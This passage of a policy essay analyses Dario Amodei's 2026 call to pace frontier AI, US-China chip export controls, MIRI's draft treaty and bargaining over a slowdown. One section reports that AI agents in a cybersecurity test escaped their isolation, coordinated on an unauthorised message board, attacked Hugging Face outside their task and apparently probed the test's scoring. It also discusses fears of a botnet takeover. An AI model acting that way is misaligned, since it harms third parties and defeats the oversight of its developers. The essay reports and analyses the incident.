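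Coxon added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose words that would sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear. If Coxon is right, AI companies' public statements understate how worried their staff are, although critics often accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products.

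Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. In 2024 Max Tegmark had challenged anyone who disagreed with him to publish a plan for controlling AGI. Hubinger came close to conceding that Anthropic could not meet that challenge.

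"If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios. The 2013 model of an AI race makes the same prediction. Anthropic's campaign for chip controls suited its business, but Coxon gave up his equity in the company to leave, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, although it doesn't prove he is right about the danger.

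### Amodei's two reasons

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

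His other reason was an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the company's systems. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

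The attack did little economic damage. Amodei was more troubled that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and that some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies, including Anthropic, had suffered similar but milder incidents, and he wanted every developer to act as if the attack had been its own failure.

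The attack is better evidence than Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months, which he offered only as a worry, because the attack happened and an outside organisation investigated it. Someone who doubts the forecast still has to explain why hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had asked for.

### Why not in 2023?

In March 2023 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023, he argued, could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

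He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them even a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

This reasonably explains why laboratory research would have gained little from a pause in 2023. But Amodei also valued pacing because it would give the public more time to decide how to use AI, and that benefit did not depend on better models to study. If legislators had started on the problem in 2023, they might have had rules ready before agents could attack anyone.

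### The three steps

Amodei wanted each leading AI company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did.

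Companies that agree to a slower pace need some way of knowing whether their competitors are keeping to it. Evaluators could check this, although they do not slow companies down themselves. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, wrote that no laboratory had promised to act alone like this before, though he considered the measures modest.

The slowdown itself would come from coordination among democracies, where companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law.

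The last step was global coordination, in which the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments and find ways to verify compliance. Amodei did not insist on taking the steps in order, so American companies might accept limits well before China did. This was the part of the plan most likely to alarm hawks.

### The demands on China

Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world.

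Anthropic had asked for all of this in May, arguing that AI was advancing faster by the day, which left little time to secure the American lead. By September, Amodei was citing the same acceleration as a reason to slow down.

He promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the lead, and he needed chip controls to keep that promise. Suppose that AI is 12 months from a critical level of capability at its present speed, and American companies slow down enough to take 24. If China is seven months behind and keeps its present speed, it gets there first, in 19 months. To prevent this, Washington would have to cut China's speed by at least 21%, so that those 19 months of work took more than 24. If American companies took 36 months, to gain two years, the cut would have to be at least 47%.

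These cuts would have to come quickly and on top of the controls already in force. Some of Amodei's measures work faster than others. A company that rents out chips can cut off a Chinese customer the same day. Stopping the sale of chipmaking machines takes much longer to have an effect, because Chinese factories can keep using the machines they have. If Amodei was right that the danger was 6 to 12 months away, the controls on machines would mostly take effect too late to help with this slowdown, though they could matter for a longer one.

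### Support from other companies, and doubts about their motives

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the essay almost immediately. They and Amodei competed fiercely with one another, but now agreed in public that the industry was moving too fast. Altman and Musk risked little by supporting the essay, since Amodei was asking for limits that would apply to everyone.

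In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and would stay in front if every company slowed down equally. The company had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was telling investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion.

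That is a good reason to want governments to set the limits, and Amodei himself said companies would need their help. It is a weaker reason to reject the limits. A leading company that expected to stay ahead could also prefer no limits, especially if it was about to sell shares whose price depended on rapid growth.

### The hawks' response

President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were not persuaded, and all three gave priority to keeping the American lead over China. Hawkish commentators called the plan a gift to Beijing.

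This objection is unfair to the essay as a whole, because Amodei also wanted to slow China and had asked for stricter controls than the administration's. It applies better to his second step alone. If American companies accepted limits while Congress delayed the chip measures, the lead would shrink every month, and Epoch AI estimated that it was only about seven months to begin with.

The reaction also shows how little safety advocates had gained from their alliance with the hawks on chips. They had supported the hawks' bills in Congress for more than a year, but when the coalition's best-known member asked for something the hawks did not already want, he got little in return. The administration owed him no favors, since he had publicly attacked its decision to allow H200 sales to China.

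Amodei tried to reassure hawks by telling CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". Few safety advocates have described themselves this way in public. Shultz (2026) quoted the remark in a scornful article, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Shultz thought Amodei was promoting a cold war over AI while denying it.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objected in more detail. He accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asked which capabilities the lead was supposed to be in, how large it had to be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. A country also needs factories, energy, engineers, minerals and allies to win a war, and China is strong in several of these.

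Amodei could answer that AI may become powerful enough to outweigh everything else. Bauschard anticipated this and asked why the United States should then be expected to control it. The attack on Hugging Face made this question difficult to answer, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents during a test and Amodei expected later ones to be much more dangerous. Unless developers learned to control AI, a national lead would guarantee less as the technology became more powerful.

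### Beijing's response

Chinese officials replied on 14 September, about ten days before Xi Jinping was due in Washington. The Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan pointed out that the ministry was treating an executive's blog post as White House policy.

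The state-run Global Times collected criticism from Chinese experts, which People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) republished:

- Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal hostile and groundless. He argued that Amodei admitted pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wanted to hold China back and widen the American lead.
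- Xiao Qian, of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.
- Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots and other embodied AI at a Shenzhen institute, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

State media chose these experts, so their agreement with one another means little. But American critics also made Xiang's argument, so it deserves an answer. Restricting a rival's technology does not rule out an agreement with it. The United States and its allies limited technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades during the Cold War, and the two superpowers still negotiated limits on nuclear weapons.

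But the superpowers made those agreements when their arsenals were roughly equal, and neither had to accept a permanent disadvantage. Amodei wanted China to cooperate while the United States stayed ahead. Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing would never accept a pacing deal on those terms.

### The summit and the White House accord

Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September. He and Trump agreed to start a dialogue on what they called "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Altman was reportedly due to attend the state dinner, and Shultz was relieved that it was Altman and not Amodei.

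If American AI agents attacked Chinese computers the way OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate act of war. Washington could use an incident channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, and to help stop it. The two governments probably found the channel easy to agree on because it doesn't require them to slow their companies down or trust each other in general.

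Beijing condemned Amodei's essay in the middle of the month but still reached this agreement before the month ended. But the two governments had been preparing for the summit anyway, so the essay may have done little to help or hinder the talks.

Trump soon showed how narrow the agreement was when he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety at the start of October (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He put more emphasis on a voluntary accord with American companies. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that the leaders of six companies had promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and says that Anthropic and Nvidia were also at the White House meeting. The administration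 was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

The accord went further than the hawks' arguments about the race would have suggested. The Trump administration had spent most of two years removing rules on AI, and now it was asking companies to let outsiders check their work. But audits and board oversight can make development safer without slowing it, so Trump could support them without giving up any of the American lead.

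Trump travelled to China in mid-November, after the scandal over Jensen Huang and Nvidia. McFaul (2026), a former American ambassador to Russia, used the occasion to argue in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* for something between full containment and unlimited cooperation. He warned that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years.

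### A proposed law

Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he did not want obeying the federal law to shield companies from liability for harm.

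Amodei was asking Congress for a law to slow American AI, but he also supported the three chip bills in the planned defence bill. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, included a strategy for American "victory" in AI.

The two requests were at very different stages:

| What Amodei wanted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has some, and the White House accord encourages similar steps at other companies |
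| Limits on the pace of AI in democracies | An outline for a law, and voluntary commitments that concern oversight more than speed |
| Coordination with China | A dialogue and an incident channel, but Trump has rejected calls for joint work on safety |
| Tighter chip controls | Three bills in the planned defence bill |

The chip controls were closest to becoming law, and they were the part that hawks had wanted all along. The speed limit had few supporters. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals.

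### The objection from safety advocates

Zvi Mowshowitz supported the three chip bills and most of the proposed law, but he thought Amodei had left the main problem unsolved. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence and that this made its competitors race too.

Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company adopts good safety practices and others copy them. For example, he says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in it. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

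Mowshowitz liked the hiring example but rejected the bargain. He considered Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he saw little benefit in getting competitors to match them if that meant a faster race. He also pointed out that a company can encourage good practices from second place, as Amodei conceded.

The White House accord gives Amodei some support, since other companies accepted outside checks within weeks of Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators. But the attack on Hugging Face had given all of them a reason to accept checks, and the president had invited them to sign, so Anthropic's example is hard to credit with much of the result. It is also hard to measure how much Anthropic has sped up its competitors, so the choice between Amodei and Mowshowitz depends largely on how good one thinks Anthropic's safety work is. Hubinger's admission that the company did not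 yet have a plan favours Mowshowitz.

The same objection applies to countries. Amodei wanted the United States to slow down only as far as its lead allowed, and to widen that lead by holding China back. A Chinese official who believed him would expect China to stay behind no matter how carefully its companies behaved, and would have good reason to spend more on domestic chips. American companies might then have to speed up again.

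Mowshowitz did not take the argument this far. He agreed with Amodei that the United States had other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is plausible for audits and tests, which take days or weeks, but doubtful for the year or two that Amodei had hoped in September to gain.

### Which of Amodei's views changed

Amodei seems to have changed his mind about speed in response to evidence. He is one of the few people in this history who said in advance what would change their minds and then changed them. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that people who wanted a pause first needed to find compelling evidence of danger. When he thought such evidence had appeared, he described it, explained why it mattered and accepted outside evaluators at his own company.

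He also had other motives. After Coxon's resignation, Anthropic needed to show that it took its own warnings seriously, and a slowdown for everyone would protect its lead over its competitors. These motives may explain why he published when he did, but they explain the proposal itself less well, because he could have answered Coxon with a smaller step than a legal limit on how fast Anthropic may improve its models.

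His view of cooperation with Beijing changed less. In early 2025 he was sceptical of any deal. By late 2026 he had made coordination with China part of his plan and praised the incident channel, but he still wanted to pursue coordination "while also holding the line on export controls".

He did not change his view on the American lead. He wrote in November that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This was defensible, because the events of the summer concerned American agents and the speed of AI research. He learned nothing new from them about how the Chinese government would use powerful AI, so someone who feared Chinese domination in May had just as much reason to fear it in September.

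But Amodei thought the danger of losing control had grown, and that should have changed how he weighed the two fears. In the earlier invented example of a race, the chance of Chinese restraint needed to justify stopping fell from 31% to 5% as the risk of losing control rose from 50% to 70%. Similarly, with a slowdown, it makes sense to give up more of the lead for a better chance of an agreement as the risk rises, for instance by offering to relax some chip controls if China accepts inspections. Amodei instead asked for both the agreement and the full set of controls.

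## Chip controls as a means to a treaty

Dario Amodei wanted chip controls so that democracies could slow down and still stay ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also supports strict chip controls, but as part of a treaty that would stop both the United States and China from developing superintelligence. Supporting chip controls therefore doesn't commit anyone to a race. A third group would offer to ease the controls if China agrees to slow down too.

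### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit AI training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
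| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover models that companies were already training in 2024. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Companies could keep running existing models, and the coalition could allow larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, which are similar to Max Tegmark's "tool AI".

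To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller cluster could not easily break the ban. Verification would work in four steps:

1. Within 120 days, each country finds its larger clusters, brings them into declared facilities and registers them. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
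2. Inspectors from other members check the registers against records and the sites themselves.
3. Inspectors, cameras and power meters monitor what the chips are doing. Inspectors can also rerun a job to see whether the owner described it truthfully. If they can't tell what a chip is doing, the owner has to switch it off.
4. Monitors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. A factory that they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.

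The draft also bans research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two more years at that rate, 16 H100s could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁴-FLOP model in 81 days instead of two years. Governments would enforce the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which would be harder than counting chips.

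The draft sets nearly the same terms for the United States and China. Each would have a veto on the coalition's council, and an American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature for a medium-sized training run. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so most of the American controls on chip sales to China would end when China joined. Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips.

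Chipmaking machines would stay under tighter control, because a country could join the treaty, build factories and then leave. Even sales between members would need the consent of both the United States and China. If the Netherlands joined, China could block the sale of a Dutch machine to a factory in Arizona.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up the American lead and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. They want the plan to last until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which could take decades.

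The draft may also now be too weak. It warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to restrict running models as well as training them. In September 2026 Amodei said AI systems were already helping to build their successors. If he is right, letting companies run their existing models freely is riskier than it seemed in 2025.

### Trading the controls for a slowdown

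Salib had a more limited goal than MIRI. He and his co-author, the philosopher Simon Goldstein, thought China would reject any slowdown that left it permanently in second place. They concluded that Washington should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. Chips are an obvious target, since China still makes far fewer than it wants.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a threat could work. Suppose that Beijing values the possible outcomes as follows:

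| Outcome | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|
| Race under the present controls | 40 |
| Race under much tighter controls | 25 |
| Both countries slow down and Washington relaxes the controls | 35 |
| Both countries slow down but Washington keeps tight controls | 20 |

Under the present controls, racing is worth 40 to Beijing and a deal to slow down is worth 35, so Beijing would rather race. If Washington threatens to tighten the controls, racing is worth only 25 and Beijing prefers the deal. But if Beijing expects tight controls whether or not it signs, the deal is worth only 20, so it races.

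If *r* is the chance that Washington keeps its promise to relax the controls, the deal is worth 20 + 15*r*, which is more than 25 only if *r* is above one third. The threat therefore works only if the promise is believable, and a hawk who wants China to have fewer chips permanently has no reason to make it. Jake Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" did not include a point at which the controls would have achieved their purpose.

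The threat also weakens as China learns to manage without American chips. Alibaba said it was training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's, according to Dunya News' *Beijing warns against tech 'iron curtain' of export controls* (2026). In the example, once racing under tight controls is worth more than 35 to Beijing, even a completely trustworthy promise would not persuade it. But Dunya News also reported that the latest American restrictions had slowed some Chinese models, so Washington could still use controls as a threat in December 2026.

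### Would Washington give the controls up?

Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, also wants an eventual safety agreement. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* proposed "maximum pressure" before the May 2026 summit. He thought that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24, and that Beijing would then be frightened enough of American AI to accept limits on its own AI in return for modest limits on American AI.

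McGuire did not want the talks to cover export controls, so China could not get more chips by signing. Under his plan, the United States would instead offer some restraint of its own. This bargain is possible, but the United States has less reason to restrain itself the further ahead it is. McGuire also expected China to keep its word because superior American AI would detect any cheating. That would require the American lead to last as long as the agreement, leaving China in the permanent second place that Salib thought it would refuse.

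Washington has shown that it will trade the controls, though not for safety. Trump asked for 20% of the revenue from some chip sales to China and settled for 15%, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) attributes the softer policy to fear of Chinese controls on rare earths, a group of metals that American industry needs. Beijing therefore has leverage of its own, which any deal would have to take into account.

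If Congress passes the AI OVERWATCH Act, a president who wants to offer chips in return for inspections might have to persuade the hawks who wrote the bill. But Beijing might take a promise more seriously if Congress had agreed to it.

### Do the controls make agreement less likely?

Some effective altruists think export controls are a declaration of hostility and enough to start an arms race. They argue that the controls push the American and Chinese economies apart, so each country has less to lose from a conflict. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations called the controls "an act of aggression" and wanted Washington to consider loosening them in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Paul Triolo thought tighter controls would make technical talks on safety harder.

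Supporters of the controls reply that a country should disarm as part of a treaty, not before it. They also argue that most of the diplomatic damage has already been done, since the controls date from 2022. Opponents answer that the United States has plenty of leverage but lacks trust, which relaxing the controls would partly restore. They also point out that neither Biden nor Trump imposed controls to get a joint pause. This is a good objection to treating the existing controls as a bargaining position, because Washington has never told Beijing what it could do to have them lifted.

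The first official talks on AI between the two countries, held in Geneva in May 2024, give some support to the opponents. By McGuire's account, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials behind those controls, led the American team. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blamed the mismatch between the delegations. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who heads the AI Policy Network, argued in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall) that the talks had failed because Washington had no leverage. But the controls had been in force for 19 months when the talks took place, so if they give Washington leverage, it already had some in Geneva.

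Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The controls did not prevent that agreement, but neither side had to give up much to reach it. MacCarthy and Schonander use it as a model for future talks, in which each country would adopt precautions it wanted anyway. They reject trading chips for safety. Their approach could help against hackers and terrorists, whom both governments fear, but it is less suited to a slowdown, which neither wants to begin alone.

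Scientists from the two countries also kept talking after 2022. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others held the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in England in October 2023, the same month Washington tightened the controls. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" for AI. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people make weapons of mass destruction. They met again in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. Researchers can agree on such principles more easily than governments because researchers don't have to give up chips or a lead.

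In Beijing in 2026, Beall met Communist Party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and security strategists. They complained first about export controls, then about limits on remote access to chips and trade blacklists, and only then asked to discuss managing the risks of AI. Beall, who wants tighter controls and narrow cooperation, took this as proof that pressure was working. But the order could equally mean that the controls get in the way of a conversation his hosts wanted to have.

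Chinese officials have also criticised the controls without making their removal a condition for talks:

- On 28 September 2026 the Foreign Ministry said it was willing to continue the government dialogue on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This came days after a summit that Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, criticised as a missed opportunity.
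- On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, partly to ensure "that AI remains under human control". The two governments were making progress on their dialogue and incident channel at the time, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).
- On 4 December the Foreign Ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", after Washington had restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

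The October proposal would restrict the export of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, which makes it harder for Beijing to argue that export controls are inherently hostile. It also shows that each side can respond to the other's restrictions with its own.

Talks have survived the controls, but none of these statements includes an offer to limit Chinese AI in return for chips. In mid-September Beijing warned that AI threatened China's political stability but dismissed American calls to slow down (Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chinese experts in state media suspected that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). An American offer to lift specific controls in return for specific limits on Chinese AI would test whether Beijing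 objects to any slowdown or only to one that leaves China behind.

### One policy with three aims

People who agree about restricting chips today may want very different things later:

| | To keep a lead | To get a bargain | To halt superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to deny chips | China | China, until it agrees to slow down | Every country outside the agreement |
| What American developers must do | Nothing | Slow down as well | Stop large training runs and admit inspectors |
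| When to lift the controls | When China is no longer a rival | In stages, as China keeps its promises | For members, when they accept monitoring; for everyone, when superintelligence can be built safely |

Keeping a lead and striking a bargain also favour different kinds of control. To bargain, Washington needs something it can give and take back quickly. Cloud access to American chips suits this best, because the owner can cut it off at once. Chips are harder to take back once sold, and chipmaking machines are harder still. The restrictions on remote access that Washington introduced after the Nvidia scandal help keep a lead, but they will be useful in a bargain only if Washington is willing to lift them.

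A halt depends most on knowing where every large group of chips is. Controls on chipmaking machines help because fewer factories are easier to monitor, and location checks could show where chips go after they leave the factory. But a ban on chip sales can encourage smuggling, and smugglers have a strong reason to hide chips that legal buyers might have registered. If the ban speeds up the growth of China's own chip industry, inspectors will also have to monitor more factories that American export law doesn't reach.

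Safety advocates who want a bargain or a halt therefore have reason to ask for more than tighter controls. They could ask Congress to specify what China would have to do to get chips again, such as accepting inspections and a limit on training, and what American companies would have to do at the same time.
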